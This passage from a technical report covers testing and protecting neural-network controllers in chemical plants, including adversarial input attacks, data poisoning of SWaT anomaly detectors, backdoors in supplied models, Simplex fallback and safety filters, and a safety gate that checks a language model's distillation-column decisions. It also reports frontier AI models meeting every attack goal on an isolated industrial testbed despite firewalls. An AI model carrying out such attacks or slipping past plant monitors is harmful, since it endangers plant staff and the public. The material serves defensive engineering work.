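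| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 0% to 1.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 0.3% to 8.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 0.6% to 8.7% |

With three values changed, the search succeeded against S-DeepONet in 94.5% of cases, and random changes succeeded in 1.0%. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the search ran for about two minutes per case and must have tried far more than 50 changes. Some of the measured error is also legitimate, since even a perfect model would give a different answer given a false inlet speed. These two points are not nearly enough to explain the gap, so a network that passes thousands of random-fault tests may still be easy to attack.

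Roy and colleagues also propose a measure that engineers can calculate before deployment. Let sᵢ be the strength of the output's response to a small change in input i. The effective number of sensitive inputs is then

d = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

If a small change in the vessel temperature moves the reactor's valve by 4 percentage points, and comparable changes in the other three inputs move it by 1 point each, d is 7²/19, or about 2.6. The individual sensitivities show which sensors most need protection. But a low d does not by itself make a network easy to attack. POD-DeepONet had the lowest d, 1.02, yet changing more input values hardly helped the search, because this network can only combine 32 fixed patterns and its output cannot change as much.

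### The attacker's knowledge, access and aim

A claim that a model resists 95% of attacks means little unless it specifies the attacker. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to cause wrong outputs (an integrity violation), make the model unusable (an availability breakdown) or obtain confidential information about the model or its data (a privacy compromise). Capabilities range from altering training records, source code or live inputs to only querying the model and reading its answers.

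In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but can usually query it. Gray-box attacks lie in between. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, but they are useful for finding the worst case, and a disgruntled engineer or a supplier may have that knowledge.

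The heat-exchanger results depended heavily on these details. The search's success rate against S-DeepONet was 17.1% with one altered value and 94.5% with three. The rate with one altered value fell to zero when success required a 40% error instead of 30%. A useful claim about the reactor's network would therefore be, for example, that an attacker who knows the weights and can shift the jacket temperature reading by up to 3 °C cannot move the valve by more than 4 percentage points.

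### Threats from data collection to updating

An attacker can interfere with a model long before it enters service. The table lists a threat for each stage of a model's life and a test to detect it. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage | Threat | Test | Evidence from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Someone alters historian records, or attack periods enter the archive as normal operation | Check records against mass and heat balances and against independent laboratory logs | A list of rejected records and a fingerprint of the accepted dataset |
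| Training | Corrupted examples or altered code teach the model wrong responses | Train copies on deliberately corrupted data and measure the harm | Accuracy at each level of corruption |
| Supplied models and libraries | The model hides a response to a particular input pattern, or the software contains malicious code | Inspect the model, and test it on the plant's own data | Inspection results and the supplier's list of software components |
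| Installation | Someone swaps the model file or changes its settings | Compare fingerprints, and run the approved and installed versions on the same inputs | Matching fingerprints and outputs |
| Operation | Someone falsifies sensor readings | Search on a test rig for the most harmful readings within the attacker's stated limits | The worst output found and the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate |
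| Updating | Bad data gradually shift each retrained version | Run a copy of the update process on corrupted data | Results for every version on a locked set of tests |

Models from outside suppliers are the hardest to test. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger pattern, so a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary accuracy test. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most defences are designed for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. They cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack. A clean inspection is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and plant operators need to know where the model came from.

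CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to require vendors to provide a list of software components, ask where they host their models, and keep the ability to switch AI features off. For a network as small as the reactor's, a better option is for the owner to repeat the training and compare the weights, if the developer hands over the data, code, settings and random seeds.

Updates deserve as much attention as the first installation. Vassilev and colleagues point out that operators often retrain attack detectors on recent plant data to keep up with drift, which gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the new training data. A controller that retrains every day, like the one in the building-cooling trials, gives an attacker that chance daily. The locked tests should therefore date from before the updates began, and the update process should not have permission to change them.

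### What a heat balance can catch

Changing a few pixels in a photograph need not contradict anything else in it. In a plant, conservation of mass and energy ties the readings together. When the cooled reactor runs steadily, the heat that the water carries away equals the heat that passes through the vessel wall:

W·c·(T_jacket − T_water) = U·(T_vessel − T_jacket).

Here W is the water flow, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.19 kilojoules), and U measures how easily heat passes through the wall. If 2 kilograms of water a second enter the jacket at 15 °C and leave at 35 °C, the left side is about 168 kilowatts. The right side is also 168 kilowatts when the vessel is at 140 °C and U is 1.6 kilowatts per degree.

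If someone falsifies the vessel reading to 120 °C, the right side drops to 136 kilowatts and the two sides disagree by 19%. A check with a 5% tolerance would raise an alarm, even though 120 °C is an ordinary temperature for the vessel. Slow changes, and changes that keep several readings physically consistent, are harder to detect.

The tolerance also sets the smallest error the check can detect. Five per cent of 168 kilowatts is 8.4 kilowatts, which corresponds to an error of about 5 °C in the vessel reading. The engineers should therefore show that the control system keeps the vessel safe when that reading is wrong by 5 °C. A tighter tolerance would catch smaller errors but cause more false alarms, partly because fouling gradually lowers U.

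Such checks depend on what the plant measures. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract physical rules from attack-free records of water testbeds. Some rules matched pumps and valves to flows, and others matched tank levels to the water entering and leaving. On SWaT, five rules caught 12 of 35 recorded attacks and nine rules caught 20. WADI doesn't meter its consumers' water use, so the program found no reliable tank balances there, and the seven rules it did find caught three of 14 attacks. HAI's boiler and turbine records yielded only three weak rules, which rejected nothing.

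The figure of 20 is somewhat optimistic because the researchers loosened the settings that produced the extra rules after seeing the first set miss a ten-hour attack. The nine rules also flagged 0.36% of rows in normal data. That is tolerable for screening a batch of training data, but a live alarm with a reading every five seconds would flag about 62 normal rows a day, which could be a nuisance.

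*SRLR* (2025), which recovers the control logic of PLCs from data, has a similar limitation. If a sensor has no stable relationship with any actuator, the method can only check whether the sensor's reading stays within the normal range. In tests on Tennessee Eastman data, *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* found that masking faulty readings, an ordinary form of fault tolerance, kept the system stable but made an attack detector miss significantly more attacks. Engineers should therefore give the detector the raw readings as well as the corrected ones.

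### Corrupted training data on SWaT

Many attack detectors learn only from normal operation, so if attack records get into the training data, the detectors learn to treat attacks as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested 11 detectors on SWaT, assuming an attacker who could corrupt the training data but not the data used to set alarm thresholds or test the detectors. The most damaging experiments added between 1% and 10% as many attack records as there were normal ones. Others added random noise to normal records.

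| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Neural network for single readings (autoencoder) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

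The detector that scored best on clean data lost half its score when attack records equal to 1% of the normal ones were added. Principal component analysis, a much older method that looks for unusual correlations between readings, scored lower on clean data but lost little. A team that chose its detector by accuracy on clean data alone would have picked one of the more fragile ones. The added noise did little harm, but it was mild and random, so this result does not apply to coordinated changes.

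The experiment may understate the danger because the attacker did not calculate which records would do the most harm, and because a real failure of record-keeping could also corrupt the data used to set the thresholds. However, the experiment used a ready supply of labelled attacks, which few intruders would have.

Nijsse and colleagues tested a defence for a shared detector that several plants train without exchanging their data. Each plant trains a copy and sends only the changes in the copy's weights to a central server. Three of ten simulated plants trained on recorded attacks presented as normal operation. When the server simply averaged all the updates, the detector's recall on the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. Its overall F1 score did not fall, because the targeted attacks made up a small part of the test, so monitoring that score alone would not have revealed the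 problem.

The researchers then rejected any plant whose training data broke the nine physical rules too often. This prevented 82% of the loss in recall (95% confidence interval 61% to 102%), even though the attackers knew the rules and had adjusted their data to comply. The check still accepted 38 of the 60 adjusted batches. Part of the protection came from the adjustment, which distorted the data and made them less harmful. With only five rules, the check accepted 51 of the 60 batches and added no significant protection beyond what the distortion provided.

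All ten "plants" were slices of one testbed's records. Real plants with different equipment would be harder to cover with one set of rules. The check also works only if each plant trains on the data it submits. It missed every attack in which a plant submitted genuine data and then tampered with the weight changes, though some of the server's other defences caught these attacks. A shared training scheme therefore needs checks on both the data and the weight changes.

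### Altered readings on a simulator and a real plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a common benchmark for attacks on fault-diagnosis networks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) subjected three networks to six types of attack and tried five defences. They found the networks highly vulnerable.

Adversarial training, one of the main defences, adds altered inputs with correct labels to the training data. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* reports that this protected Tennessee Eastman classifiers against attacks on a single variable and improved their accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues, however, state that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Both findings can hold because the effect depends on the model and the data, but the first is narrow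 because the classifiers were tested against the kind of attack they were trained to resist. A plant team should also test against attacks not used in training.

Physical limits give less protection against an attacker who takes them into account. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) found that restrictions on the inputs gave considerable resistance to attacks that ignored them, but an attack designed around the restrictions still succeeded. Tests of a physics check must therefore assume that the attacker knows how it works.

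Where the test takes place also matters. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, with the same kinds of disturbance added to both. The hypothetical attacker understands the process and keeps every reading within its permitted range. Blakely allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

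The better of two neural detectors flagged at least 89% of the altered readings for two of seven kinds of disturbance on the simulator, but no more than 12% for any of nine kinds on the real facility. The best classical detector for each kind, such as principal component analysis, flagged every altered reading for six of the seven kinds on the simulator and seven of the nine on the facility. In one disturbance, the altered readings kept their normal physical relationships. The better neural detector flagged 41% of them on the simulator and 2% on the facility, while the best classical detector flagged them all on both.

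These rates are per reading rather than per attack. If the flags are evenly spread, a detector that flags 12% of readings still gives an alarm about every four minutes, which may be soon enough for a slow process. At 1%, the average wait is 50 minutes. Blakely's attacker did not try to adapt to the detectors, so a more determined one could do better. The two processes differ in more than realism, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from the simulator. It does show that a detection rate measured on Tennessee Eastman cannot replace one measured on the plant's own data.

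### How much network separation helps

Some engineers consider attacks on models a minor worry as long as the plant's control network is separate and access to it is restricted. An intruder who can falsify the reactor's temperature reading may also be able to command the cooling valve, which is simpler than misleading a neural network. A study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, described by Vassilev and colleagues, supports this view. Among 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, researchers found 100 that were deliberately misleading. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, without the mathematical optimisation that dominates research.

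CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the plant network to an AI system without giving that system persistent access to the network. This works well for a model that only forecasts maintenance. But a model that sets a reactor's cooling valve must send commands to the valve, so the design cannot isolate it in the same way.

The opposing view is that insiders, suppliers and compromised sensors bypass the separation. A supplier's model enters through an approved route, and a technician with legitimate access can miscalibrate a transmitter. Intruders may also have time to corrupt data slowly. Nijsse and colleagues cite Dragos, an industrial security company, which counted 119 ransomware groups active against industrial organisations in 2025 and found that they spent an average of 42 days inside operational networks.

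Frontier AI models met all eight attack objectives on an isolated industrial testbed in a Booz Allen laboratory. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models but often failed to stop them, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. Help Net Security also reports that, within six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. These incidents show that outsiders reach plant equipment often enough that network separation cannot be the only protection, although nobody has publicly attributed them to AI and they are not evidence of attacks on plant models.

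Roy and colleagues, Nijsse and colleagues, and Blakely all used recorded or simulated data, so their results show that models are vulnerable but not how often attackers will exploit the vulnerabilities. For the reactor, access control should come first because it also blocks direct commands to the valve. Testing the model matters most when access control offers little protection, as with a purchased model or automatic retraining.

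### What a passed red-team exercise shows

In a red-team exercise, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular red-team exercises for AI systems in plants. If the team fails to reach its objectives, the owner learns that this team did not find a way with the access and time it had. The owner can't convert that result into a failure probability, as they could with a run of passed random tests, because the next attacker may be more skilled or choose a different method. A two-week exercise is also much shorter than the 42 days in the Dragos figures.

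The choice of attack method can determine whether a test finds a weakness. Roy and colleagues found that their search outperformed a standard attack, which follows the slope of the network's error, on some types of network. A red team that used only the standard attack might have passed a vulnerable model. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed specifically for them. The record of a red-team exercise should therefore list the methods tried, the team's knowledge of the defences, the time spent and the outcome.

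A certified bound is a mathematically proved limit that holds whatever method the attacker uses. For example, a bound might be that the valve setting is never off by more than 12 percentage points if every temperature reading is wrong by at most 5 °C. Such bounds remain rare for attack detectors. A review in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) found only one guarantee, which is based on a measure of how well two time series line up rather than on a physical law.

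The bound does not cover a stolen password, a swapped model file or a reading that is wrong by 20 °C. A red team can test for all of these, for example by checking whether a contractor's laptop could change a transmitter's calibration by more than the bound.

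## Tests of fallback and safe shutdown

Some dangerous errors may remain however well a team tests the reactor's network. An attacker, a failed sensor or the network itself could cause them. Engineers therefore add simpler equipment around the network to limit the harm. This equipment needs its own tests because it rarely acts, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years.

### Stopping is not always safe

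How a control system should respond to a fault depends on the plant. A fail-safe system moves to a safe state, often a complete stop, when it detects a fault. A fail-operational system keeps operating despite the fault, usually because a second controller takes over. Graceful degradation is a compromise in which the system keeps running at reduced performance.

| Process | Effect of simply stopping | Safer response to a controller fault |
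|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | The belt halts and the material waits | Cut the power |
| Cooled reactor | Material in the vessel keeps reacting without cooling | Stop the feed but keep the cooling water flowing |
| Mine ventilation | Dangerous gas can build up | Run the fans at a fixed speed |
| Grid voltage control | The voltage can leave its limits and force other equipment to disconnect | Hand over to a simpler controller |
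| Fired heater | The flame goes out and the restart is slow | Turn the flame down first, then shut off the fuel if necessary |

A fired heater burns gas around tubes that carry a liquid. If the liquid stops flowing, the tubes can overheat and burst. Shutting off the fuel removes the hazard, but operators then have to purge the firebox and relight the burner, which can disrupt the rest of the plant. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, explains that many operators therefore delay shutting off the fuel and first reduce the burner to "minimum fire", a flame too small to damage the tubes. They can do this because the tubes usually survive for many minutes without flow.

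The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) requires designers to define the safe state for each safety function and to identify any states that are safe separately but create a hazard when they coincide, such as several vessels releasing gas to the same flare at once. A site that runs the same neural network on ten reactors should consider such combinations, because one error in the network could shut down all ten together.

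### Limits, fallback controllers and filters

The simplest protection is a limit on the network's output. A few lines of ordinary code could reject any command to open the cooling valve less than 20% or to move it faster than 5 percentage points a second. Engineers can test such code exhaustively or prove it correct. But a fixed limit must permit every setting needed in normal operation. For example, a 30% opening may be right at 138 °C but disastrous at 155 °C, and this limit allows it at both temperatures.

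The Simplex design also takes the state of the plant into account. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts as a primary controller that engineers need not fully verify, a backup controller, and a monitor that watches for violations of a safety boundary. In the reactor, each control cycle would have four steps:

1. The network proposes a valve setting.
2. The monitor predicts the plant's state at the end of the cycle if the valve takes that setting.
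3. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from the predicted state, the setting goes to the valve.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the plant safe from there onwards. They normally have to prove this in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The method suits fallback controllers that work well but are hard to verify, such as model predictive controllers. In one case study, it provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

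The design also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional fallback controller stays in charge permanently after taking over. Their version can switch back, and it retrains the network after an unsafe command. Switching back too soon is dangerous, because alternating quickly between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time for the fallback controller to settle the system before switching back.

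A safety filter lets the network control the process but corrects its unsafe commands. It makes the smallest change that satisfies the safety limits (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024). In the simplified reactor, a correction u turns a temperature error e into 1.2e − u in the next cycle. Suppose the error must not exceed 5 °C. At an error of 4.5 °C, the network outputs a correction of 0.2, which would lead to an error of 5.2 °C. The filter raises the correction to 0.4, just enough to limit the error to 5 °C.

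The filter's limit must be a recoverable state. If a partly blocked valve restricts the correction to 0.8 °C per cycle, the plant cannot hold an error of 5 °C, because an error of that size grows by 1 °C per cycle without correction. The largest error it can hold is 4 °C, so the filter must enforce that limit instead.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a practical weakness of safety filters. When a filter chatters, commands jump back and forth near the safety limit, which would wear out valves in a plant. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, including the filter in training reduced chattering in tests on a simulated drone and a real one.

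The safety instrumented system is separate from the Simplex design and does not check the network's commands. IEC requires it to stay in the safe state after a trip until someone resets it, unless the specification includes an exception, whereas a Simplex design may return control to the network within seconds.

Myklebust and colleagues combine several of these ideas in an arrangement adapted from an international technical report. Several trained functions vote on an output, a limiter restricts it, and a supervisor can switch to a simple backup if the output leaves the safe range. They recommend a human supervisor, so the plant must change slowly enough for a person to react in time.

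### The latest safe moment to switch

The fallback controller must take over while it can still rescue the plant, so the switching temperature has to allow for everything that happens before the extra cooling takes effect. Let T_limit be the temperature to avoid, r the heating rate, d the total delay, and s the largest sensor error. Let a be the speed at which the fallback controller's cooling reduces the heating rate. The latest safe switching temperature is then

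T_switch = T_limit − r·d − r²/(2a) − s.

The term r·d is the temperature rise before the cooling takes effect, and r²/(2a) is the further rise before the temperature peaks, like a car's braking distance.

Suppose the reactor normally runs at 140 °C and its trip acts at 165 °C. The monitor needs 10 seconds to detect a problem, the valve 20 seconds to open and the jacket another 60 seconds to cool, a total of 1.5 minutes. A vessel warming by 2 °C a minute gains 3 °C in that time. If the extra cooling then reduces the heating rate by 0.5 °C a minute every minute, the temperature rises another 4 °C before it stops. With a sensor error of up to 1 °C, the fallback controller must take over by 157 °C.

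At a heating rate of 4 °C a minute, the three allowances become 6, 16 and 1 °C, which lowers the switching temperature to 142 °C, barely above normal operation. A fixed switching temperature of 157 °C would trigger the monitor far too late, so the monitor must also measure the heating rate.

The formula assumes that the heating rate stays constant during the delay, but a runaway reaction speeds up. Engineers should use the fastest rate the vessel could reach before the cooling takes effect, including after a harmful command from the network. If full cooling can no longer stop the reaction above, say, 160 °C, the calculation must use that temperature instead of 165 °C.

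A fallback test should start from the worst states in which the monitor still leaves the network in control. It should also cover a fallback controller that has been idle for months. If a PID controller keeps accumulating errors while the network controls the valve, its first command after taking over can be badly wrong. Engineers can avoid this by continually matching the controller's internal values to the actual valve position. They also need to check that its settings still suit the vessel if the pipes have fouled since they last tuned the controller.

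### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

The monitor in a Simplex design needs a model of the plant. Other monitors look for signs that the network is outside the conditions engineers tested it in. The simplest compares each reading with the operating envelope. A better one also checks for unusual combinations, such as a high feed rate with a cold jacket, since each reading can be normal on its own.

A monitor can itself be a trained model, in which case it needs the same scrutiny as the network it checks. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a classifier trained on simulated cases labeled by whether they lead to a system-level failure. During operation, the classifier flags inputs similar to those that led to failure and triggers a fallback controller.

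A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm switches control to the fallback controller unnecessarily, and a miss leaves the network in control when it should not be. If a monitor checks the reactor once a minute and 0.1% of checks produce a false alarm, there will be about 526 false alarms a year. If each one puts the fallback controller in control for an hour, that controller will run the reactor for 6% of the year. A less sensitive threshold reduces this time but causes more misses.

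Blakely's comparison of neural and classical detectors showed that miss rates differ greatly between methods and between plants. Operators therefore need to measure miss rates on their own plant's data before they rely on a monitor.

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024) points out that even a fairly large sensor fault may barely change a neural network's output. A monitor that checks only that output, such as a valve command, would then miss the fault. The fault becomes dangerous later, when the plant reaches a state in which the network relies on that sensor.

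Drift is slower and needs a different monitor. Fouling, for example, reduces heat transfer through the vessel wall, which engineers can estimate each week from the reactor's temperatures and water flow. Suppose heat transfer falls by 1% a month and each weekly estimate has a typical random error of 2%. An alarm set at a 6% fall would usually sound within six months and give a false alarm about once in 14 years. An alarm set at 4% would usually sound within four months but give about one false alarm a year. For slow fouling, the earlier warning is probably worth about one extra inspection a year.

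### Experiments with learned controllers

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used an industry-standard real-time simulator to test a Simplex design on a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of its target, with a conventional controller as the fallback.

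The monitor used a barrier function, which is positive only where the fallback controller can keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the function's value one step ahead, subtracted the largest possible prediction error, and switched to the fallback controller if the result was zero or less. It also switched if any quantity could leave its permitted range in one step.

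To check that the monitor did not act too early, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The network can therefore use most of the operating range, but the margin is only about 9 milliseconds. A chemical plant would need a much longer margin because its valves take seconds to move.

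The researchers then searched for hostile inputs, starting from 100,000 states for each of three versions of the power network. They found eight, six and five states that made the neural network break the voltage limit. None of the 19 did so with the monitor and fallback controller in place. Nineteen successes show only that the miss rate is below about 15%, at 95% confidence, so the accompanying proof is stronger evidence.

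That proof depends on the plant model and on the monitor receiving the plant's true state. The model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.21%, and a reactor team is unlikely to have a model that accurate. Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work. If the network, the monitor and the fallback controller receive the same false reading, all three will act on it.

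The protection did not reduce performance in ordinary operation, because the fallback controller never took over in 100 normal runs of each version. When the fallback controller ran alone, the voltage took 42% to 52% longer to settle than under the neural network. A plant would have this slower response only while the fallback controller was active.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a filter in a much simpler test, where a learned controller balanced a simulated pole on a cart. The controller violated the safety limits in 23% of steps without protection, and adding the filter eliminated the violations without lowering its score. Penalising violations during training still left a 21.8% violation rate and gave a much lower average score.

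Results are more mixed when a protective program checks a language model's decisions. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a checking program copied the simulated column's state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and tested it against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the program kept the last accepted target and recorded the reason.

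Across 250 runs, the checking program intervened 590 times and corrected 318 actively harmful proposals. But in 534 of the interventions, including some of the harmful cases, the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a sensible proposal had no room for error. One otherwise well-behaved operating condition became unusable. The program had also rejected correct starting states until Rosenthal allowed for tiny rounding errors. A team should therefore test its protective limits and production targets together.

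At two operating conditions where the language model tended to abandon the required purity, the checks cut the median accumulated error from 6.40 to about 0.50 and from 2.41 to about 0.47, compared with about 0.38 for conventional model predictive control. The checks limited the effects of this behaviour but did not correct it. In a separate test, one extra line in the model's instructions eliminated it in all ten runs. As in Alhazmi's test on the Tennessee Eastman process, the checks also missed the start of gradual departures because they evaluated one proposal at a time.

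Protective checks also cannot make an unsuitable controller perform well. Without the checks, the language model's error when rejecting disturbances was about ten times that of conventional control. But when moving the column to new targets far from normal conditions, its error was at most 36% of the conventional controller's. Rosenthal recommends using the language model only for such replanning.

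A learned controller can trigger protective actions frequently while it is still learning on real equipment. Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025), in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, trained one directly on a Swiss particle accelerator, using additional interlocks (automatic protective rules) to monitor the beam. After a first violation, the system returned to slightly altered versions of its last valid settings. If that failed, it halted the learned controller until the beam had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

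Across five machine configurations, these interlocks acted 88 times, but only seven times after the controller had learned a reliable policy. One configuration accounted for 51 of the 88. Operators also triggered 13 interlocks in 76 minutes while changing configurations by hand. Their count is not directly comparable with the controller's, because the controller trained with a much weaker beam to limit the consequences of mistakes. The extra interlocks were also separate from the accelerator's standard protection. Still, the number of interlocks triggered during learning is a strong reason to do most of a reactor network's training in a simulator.

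### Injecting faults on purpose

Waiting for a real fault to test the protective equipment would take too long, so engineers inject faults on a test rig. For the reactor, they could connect the real controllers and trip system to a simulated vessel and run tests such as these.

| Injected fault | Required response | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The network stops updating its output | The fallback controller takes over | Time from the fault to the valve's movement |
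| The network outputs an impossible value | The limiter rejects it and the fallback controller takes over | Any valve movement before takeover |
| The network requests a plausible but dangerously low flow | The monitor switches in time | Highest vessel temperature |
| The control sensor sticks at 140 °C | The trip's separate sensor still responds | Temperature at which the feed stops |
| The cooling valve sticks | The trip stops the feed, because neither controller can help | Highest temperature after the feed stops |
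| The monitor loses power | The fallback controller takes over by default | Time without a valid command |

A timer that checks whether the network is still responding can detect only a network that has stopped. In tests of an AI chip for satellites, *Safe-NEureka* (2026) found that faults in the original chip's control circuit that had a noticeable effect mostly produced wrong results rather than a hang. With 100,000 faults injected in each scenario, its redundant design reduced the share that caused failures to between 0.20% and 0.25%, removing about 96% of problematic cases. This redundancy protects against hardware faults but not bad training, because two working copies of a badly trained network will give the same wrong answer.

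Fault injection measures the proportion of injected faults that lead to a failure, not how often faults occur. Its precision depends on the number of runs. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) injected about 1.44 million bit flips into a simulated chip design for a particle detector. Its 5,908 runs on the complete design give a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points under a cautious assumption. That is precise enough to compare two designs, but fault injection can't show how a system responds to faults the testers didn't think to inject.

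### How extra demands raise the accident rate

Even if every protective device works as designed, a poor controller can make a plant less safe by calling on them too often. Suppose the reactor also has a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, and that the trip's probability of failure on demand is 0.005. As in the flare example, the accident frequency is

demands per year × 0.01 × 0.005.

The owner's target is at most 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years.

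| Arrangement | Demands a year | Accidents a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Half |
| Learned controller | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Five times |
| Learned controller with a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | Equal |
| Learned controller with a fallback controller that prevents 80% of demands | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | Equal |

The trip and relief valve are the same in the first two rows. If the network causes one demand a year, the trip still operates in low-demand mode, but the plant is five times as dangerous as the owner allows. To meet the target with the existing trip, the network must cause no more than 0.2 demands a year. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 15 reactor-years without a demand, for example three identical reactors running for five years.

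The first edition of IEC 61511 does not allow engineers to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that does not comply with the standard. That is about one failure in 11 years, which companies commonly round to 0.1 a year. Kenexis reports the same limit in the 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still lists as current, with a 2017 amendment. To claim a lower rate, the owner has to design and maintain the controller as a safety-critical one with a safety integrity level (SIL).

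Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, who has long served on a related standards committee, considers 0.1 dangerous failures a year very pessimistic for a conventional control loop. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. Marszal still defends the limit, partly because operators sometimes leave loops in manual mode and plants often change control settings without formal review. But 0.1 a year could be optimistic for a neural network. The clause limits the failure rate engineers may claim but does not show that a particular network achieves that rate.

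The standard also limits the risk reduction engineers may claim for a protective action inside the ordinary control system, such as minimum fire or a fallback controller, to a factor of at most 10 (less than 10 in the first edition). The fallback controller in the last row needs only a factor of five. But Kenexis warns that engineers cannot count equipment as protection against a demand that its own failure caused, so they can claim no risk reduction for a fallback controller that shares the network's failed sensor or computer.

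If demands rise above one a year, the trip enters high-demand mode. Lundteigen and colleagues note that a SIL 2 function must then tolerate one hardware fault. The standard does not require this in low-demand mode. The reactor's single sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve would no longer be enough. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. The calculation supports this criticism, because the accident frequency rises steadily with the demand rate, with no jump at one a year. Owners should therefore track the actual demand rate, and IEC requires them to compare it with the rate they assumed.

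### Whether an independent trip is enough

One argument against requiring evidence about the network is that an independent safety system will stop an accident anyway. In a careful version of this argument, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes treating a trained component as not safety-related if a separate safety mechanism monitors it and meets the SIL that the component would otherwise need. The two must be sufficiently independent, and engineers must analyse and remove failures that could affect both.

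This is a good way to avoid assigning a SIL to a neural network, but independence is hard to achieve. Suppose the network and the trip shared one temperature sensor with the dangerous failure rate in Lundteigen and colleagues' example, 10⁻⁶ per hour or about 0.009 a year. If the sensor stuck at a low reading, the network would undercool the vessel and the trip would not respond, leaving only the relief valve. This cause alone would produce about 9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, nearly nine times the target. IEC permits such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The trip needs its own sensor here because the risk of sharing one is too high.

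A trip protects only against the hazards for which engineers designed it. If the network overcools the reactor, unreacted material builds up while the temperature looks safe. When the vessel warms again, that material can react all at once, and a trip that stops the feed does not remove it. Engineers could add a second safety function to limit the build-up, but they first need to test the network to discover that it can create this hazard.

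Unneeded shutdowns can affect safety as well as production, because restarting a plant carries risks and frequent false trips give operators a reason to bypass the trip. IEC requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips.

The demand-rate calculation is the strongest objection, because it applies even when the trip is fully independent and covers the right hazard. The usual reply, to install a more reliable trip as in the table's third row, works only if engineers know how many demands the network causes. The team therefore still needs evidence about the network, though an independent trip makes that evidence easier to obtain. The team no longer has to show that every valve setting is correct, only that the network causes few enough demands, creates no hazard that lacks its own protection, and shares no critical equipment with the trip.

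### People as the fallback

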